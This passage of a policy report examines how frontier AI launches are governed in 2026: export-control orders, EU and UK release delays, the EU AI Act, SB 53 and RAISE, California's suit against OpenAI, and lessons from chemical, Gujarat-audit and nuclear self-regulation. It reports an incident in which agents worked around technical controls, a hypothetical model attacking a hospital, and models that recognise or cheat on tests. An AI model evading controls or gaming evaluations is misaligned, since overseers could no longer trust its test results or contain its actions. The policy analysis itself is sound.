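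Fear of a similar order can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. Axios's source said OpenAI began working with the administration on the launch before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cooperate. According to The Information, Altman told staff that cooperating was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

The table separates what companies had to do from what officials asked them to do.

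| Date in 2026 | Government action | Binding on the company? | Known effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No | None announced |
| 2 June | Executive order on frontier models | No | Set up the voluntary route |
| 12 June | Export-control letter to Anthropic | Yes | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn |
| June | Request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | No | Limited preview for 13 days |
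| August | Federal review of up to 30 days | No | Terms not public |

CAISI's new agreements, like those from 2024, cover testing before and after public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The renegotiated 2024 agreements reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Anthropic already had an agreement and had let the government test Fable's safeguards, but neither protected it from an order three days after launch.

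### Delays in Europe

The Fable order was a single case. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) looks for the effect of ordinary regulation on 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It counts a release as affected if the model reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or not at all, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason.

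Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The study lists 68 cases. The percentages work out to about 41 in the EU and 26 in the UK, so the researchers seem to count a model held back from both markets as two cases.

Regulation was tentatively identified as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%. In nine others, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video faced more obstacles than those limited to text.

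The effect on access to the best models was small. UK users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it led the index, but software developers in the EU could use it at the same time as those in the United States.

These results are fairly good evidence that law can change where and when a company launches. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because the main obstacle was privacy law rather than rules about dangerous capabilities. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act delayed any launches. But its rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the EU couldn't enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended.

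The causes are also uncertain. The report has not been peer reviewed, and a company that isn't ready to launch in Europe may prefer to blame regulators. Readers can't always tell from public sources whether regulation was the real reason.

GovAI's method uses the United States as the baseline, so it also misses delays to the US launch itself. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, launches its model Heron in Boston on 1 March and in Berlin on 1 April because of an EU rule. By GovAI's method, this is a one-month delay. If the same rule makes Larkfield hold back both launches until 1 April, the measured delay is zero, although the rule has had a larger effect. Safety testing is likely to delay both launches, because a company that has to test a model for one market may wait for the results before selling it anywhere.

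Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none for models released to the public in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that American national security measures may now limit European access more than European regulation does. The Fable order fits that view, since it cut off users in Europe along with everyone else.

### What the laws require before a launch

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all impose duties on developers of frontier models, but none requires a regulator's approval before a launch.

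| Law | Applies from | Main duties before or at release | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce systemic risks | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
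| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time of deployment | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report on models, much as in California | State attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

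The EU's law comes closest to controlling releases. If a model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. This power applies to models already on the market, so the company still decides whether to release a model in the first place. Following the EU's Code of Practice, with its 20 business days of testing, is one way for a company to show that it complies with the law.

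California's law makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes under the law, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate documents for their legal duties, so a promise in their voluntary frameworks doesn't automatically become enforceable.

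The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, about every six and a half minutes. The EU's maximum, 3% of revenue, would be about $2.4 billion. If a company of that size had a 10% chance of receiving the maximum fine for one violation, the expected cost would be $100,000 in California and about $240 million in the EU. Only the EU figure is large enough to outweigh the profit from an early launch like the one in the Larkfield example. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because California can fine a company for several violations and the Commission may impose much less than the maximum.

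China, by contrast, has required filings for generative AI services since 2023, as Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck notes in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). He argues that the US government couldn't go beyond voluntary review without Congress, because existing national security laws offer "no obvious basis for compelled model submission". The Fable order restricted who could use a model and didn't compel Anthropic to submit one, so it doesn't directly contradict his argument. But it gave Anthropic a very strong reason to cooperate with government testers.

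Congress had not filled the gap by the summer of 2026. In March the administration sent it a framework that would override state AI laws, but the framework had not become law by June. In early June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The draft would override state and local laws on AI development but keep those on deployment. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes the override as temporary. Depending on how courts drew the line between development and deployment, such a bill could replace parts of the California and New York laws with a national audit requirement, though an audit isn't the same as approval of a launch.

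### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also sue under older laws that aren't specific to AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over how it tested its models before the Hugging Face attack. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The office says the company "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

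The L.A. Times' account of the filing quotes earlier statements from OpenAI but no response to the allegations. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot," pointed to the safeguards it was adding in response, and argued that spreading AI's benefits and power widely is safer than concentrating them.

Either side can use statements like these as evidence. OpenAI has said the attack showed that highly capable agents "are now able to work around technical controls". California could cite this as an admission that the danger is real. OpenAI could answer that "now" means the danger had only just appeared, which made it harder to foresee. The company's earlier safety documents may matter more because they can show what it knew about its models before the attack.

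Suppose Larkfield publishes a system card warning that Heron can break into corporate networks, along with a promise to monitor every test. It then runs a test without monitoring, and Heron attacks a hospital. The warning helps show that Larkfield knew about the danger, and the promise helps show that it misled the public about its precautions. If Larkfield had published neither, the state would have to find the same facts in internal records.

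California is seeking those records too. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions. A court case could produce better evidence than any voluntary report, such as emails showing when OpenAI had planned to launch a model and why it changed the date. So far these are only allegations about unreleased models during testing, and the suit has had no known effect on a release.

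The suit may also lead companies to make vaguer commitments. A lawyer could reasonably advise Larkfield to replace "we monitor every test" with "we take appropriate precautions", which is much harder to break but gives the public much less information. SB 53 limits this tactic by requiring large developers to publish a framework and forbidding materially false or misleading statements about how they follow it. But each company still chooses its own thresholds and can make them vague.

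## Evidence on self-regulation and auditing from other industries

The evidence on AI companies lacks a good comparison group, but some studies of factories have one. Some American chemical companies joined a voluntary safety programme while others stayed out, and the law required both groups to report their pollution. In India, researchers used a lottery to decide which factories got independent auditors.

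### A pledge without penalties

Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the programme could enforce. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. One code told companies to keep reducing waste without saying by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. The association had never expelled a company for falling short, and a board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, as companies also do under the Seoul commitments.

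King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. The researchers took each plant's emissions from a federal register and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They then compared the result with an estimate of what a plant of that size, in that branch of the industry, would normally emit that year.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that method depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the programme did harm and somewhat better evidence that it did not speed up improvement.

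The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those ten years. In the firm-level results, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about two. Without this comparison, readers might have credited the programme with the industry-wide reduction.

### Companies that choose to join

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so comparing members with non-members can give a misleading picture of its effect. The comparison will understate the effect if companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, and overstate it if companies that were going to cut pollution anyway join for the publicity.

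Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this distortion by looking for factors that make a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. In an earlier working paper, they use Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join the programme, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member. That pressure wouldn't directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner, so researchers can use it to separate the effect of membership from Dow's reasons for joining. The method assumes that cleaner techniques developed at one plant don't spread to the company's other plants.

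The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to between three and four years of that decline.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no reduction on average and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. It also reports that members' air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members, but the programme's apparent success disappears once the comparison accounts for which companies joined. The same problem affects the scores in which the first signatories of the White House commitments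 did better than later ones.

King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme can make pollution worse because membership acts as a "smoke screen", making careful and careless companies look alike and taking pressure off the careless ones. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its programme. The programme may therefore have protected the industry's reputation without reducing its pollution. An AI pledge that every large developer signs could have the same effect if customers and officials treat the signature as proof of good conduct.

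### Accidents and outside certification

The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was much smaller, at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

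A likely explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies may have used the programme's advice where it also saved them money. AI companies likewise have stronger commercial reasons to prevent harms that fall on themselves than harms that fall on others.

The trade association later made outside certification mandatory. It announced the change in 2002, launched certification in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. This created a natural test of whether certification improves a voluntary programme.

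*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the programme introduced third-party certification. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, it found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. These results don't support the idea that certification made the programme effective, though they don't rule out a small benefit.

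The auditors' criteria may explain the result. According to a preliminary draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but didn't require any particular level of emissions. A certified plant could therefore still pollute heavily. Audits under the White House Accord have the same weakness.

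Certification of management systems sometimes works. Two studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental standard, found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care modelled its certification on that standard, so the difference in their results is hard to explain. Part of the reason may be that government rules covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for a voluntary programme to add.

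### Auditors the factory can't choose

The strongest evidence on auditing comes from Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit an audit every year. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

That system had strict rules on paper. The regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. In practice, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200–300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, and some auditors had evidently not taken them.

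The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. Half kept the existing system, and the researchers changed four things for the other half:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

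Toward the end of the experiment, the agency also took unannounced readings at some of the plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what the plants emitted.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new system, in which plants could not dismiss auditors and someone might check the auditors' work, cut that share by 80%, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same auditors reported more honestly under the new one.

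Average pollution from the plants then fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a typical plant would move from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The regulator found the results convincing enough to act on, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment.

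### When companies do what they promised

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities that had voluntarily promised to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when the facilities had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

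Those two findings can both hold, because a company that signs up freely may mean its promise, while one that signs up under threat may only want the threat to go away. Close inspection makes it harder for either to neglect the promise. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". If AI companies behave the same way, pledges will have the least effect on the developers that people worry about most.

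The usual example of self-regulation that worked is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox's summary, he considered it important that the industry had few companies, that government regulation limited competition between them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind the institute as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

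This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries, almost every company tends to join such a scheme at the same time, so there are few non-members for comparison. Nuclear plants might have become safer after Three Mile Island even without INPO, because the commission had its own reasons to demand improvements. But the conditions Rees lists are consistent with the other studies. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, likewise finds that effective programmes have outside pressure to discipline members and often use third parties to check compliance.

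| | Responsible Care before certification | Gujarat's new audits | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Randomly assigned auditors | The industry's institute | Mostly evaluators the company accepts |
| Who can punish | The association, which never expelled anyone for falling short | The state regulator | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Governments, with limited or disputed powers |
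| What they check | Management practices | Emissions | Plant operations | Models, safeguards and some company practices |
| Result | More pollution than equivalent non-members, but fewer accidents | More honest reports and less pollution | Credited with safer plants | Some better safeguards, but no known launch stopped by an evaluator alone |

### Which lessons carry over to AI

Of the lessons from other industries, the one about who picks the evaluator applies best to AI. AI companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back, much as plants in Gujarat could replace an auditor. METR works unpaid, which removes one of the pressures on Gujarat's auditors, but it still needs companies to invite it back. AI evaluators also care about safety for its own sake and have published findings that embarrassed the companies they evaluated, so there is no reason to expect false reports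 on the scale found in Gujarat. Evaluators are more likely to accept a narrower question or a shorter test to keep a company's cooperation than to falsify results.

AI companies could adopt a version of Gujarat's system. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, and its rivals would pay into a common fund. An independent body would choose an evaluator by lot, pay it a fixed fee and set the length of the test. Another evaluator would repeat one test in five. The main difficulty is that few organisations can test a model for, say, biological risks. Choosing by lot between only two evaluators would give little protection, particularly if both depend on Larkfield for access to its other models.

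The lesson about having a regulator as a backstop partly applies to AI. Auditing in Gujarat and self-regulation in the nuclear industry were both backed by an authority that could close a plant. Outside evaluators can make a broken AI pledge easier to detect, but they can't impose such a penalty. The order against Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that the US government can, but it was a single case on disputed legal grounds, whereas a nuclear operator knew which authority could shut it down and roughly what would lead it to do so.

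AI has few leading developers, as the nuclear industry did, but they compete much harder. A nuclear company could shut a reactor for repairs without losing its customers to a rival, whereas an AI company that delays a launch may lose its lead.

The biggest difference between pollution audits and AI evaluations is measurement. An inspector in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney a couple of weeks after the auditor and expect a similar reading. AI test results can be harder to check because some models recognise tests or cheat on them. Some findings are easier to check. If an evaluator reports a way around a safeguard, a second evaluator can test whether it still works on the released model.

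Repeated inspection also made cheating riskier in Gujarat. If an auditor falsified one reading at each of ten plants, and each reading had an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, there was about an 89% chance that at least one would be checked. At that rate, an AI evaluator who tests two models a year would have only a 36% chance of being checked at least once. A company launches new models often enough to build a record, but each evaluation covers a different system, so a bad result on one doesn't prove that the evaluator was wrong about another.

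The legal limits on pollution also stayed the same while the auditors worked, whereas AI companies can rewrite their own thresholds. Even an honest evaluator can't hold a company to a limit it can change. A plant can reduce its emissions the month after a bad audit, but a company can't take back model weights it has released.

These studies are evidence about whether companies keep expensive promises, which is related to decisions about launching a product, but none of them measured those decisions. King and Lenox could study the question only because American plants had to report their emissions whether or not they had joined the programme, and they noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies have no comparable duty to report planned launch dates or what they changed after an outside test.
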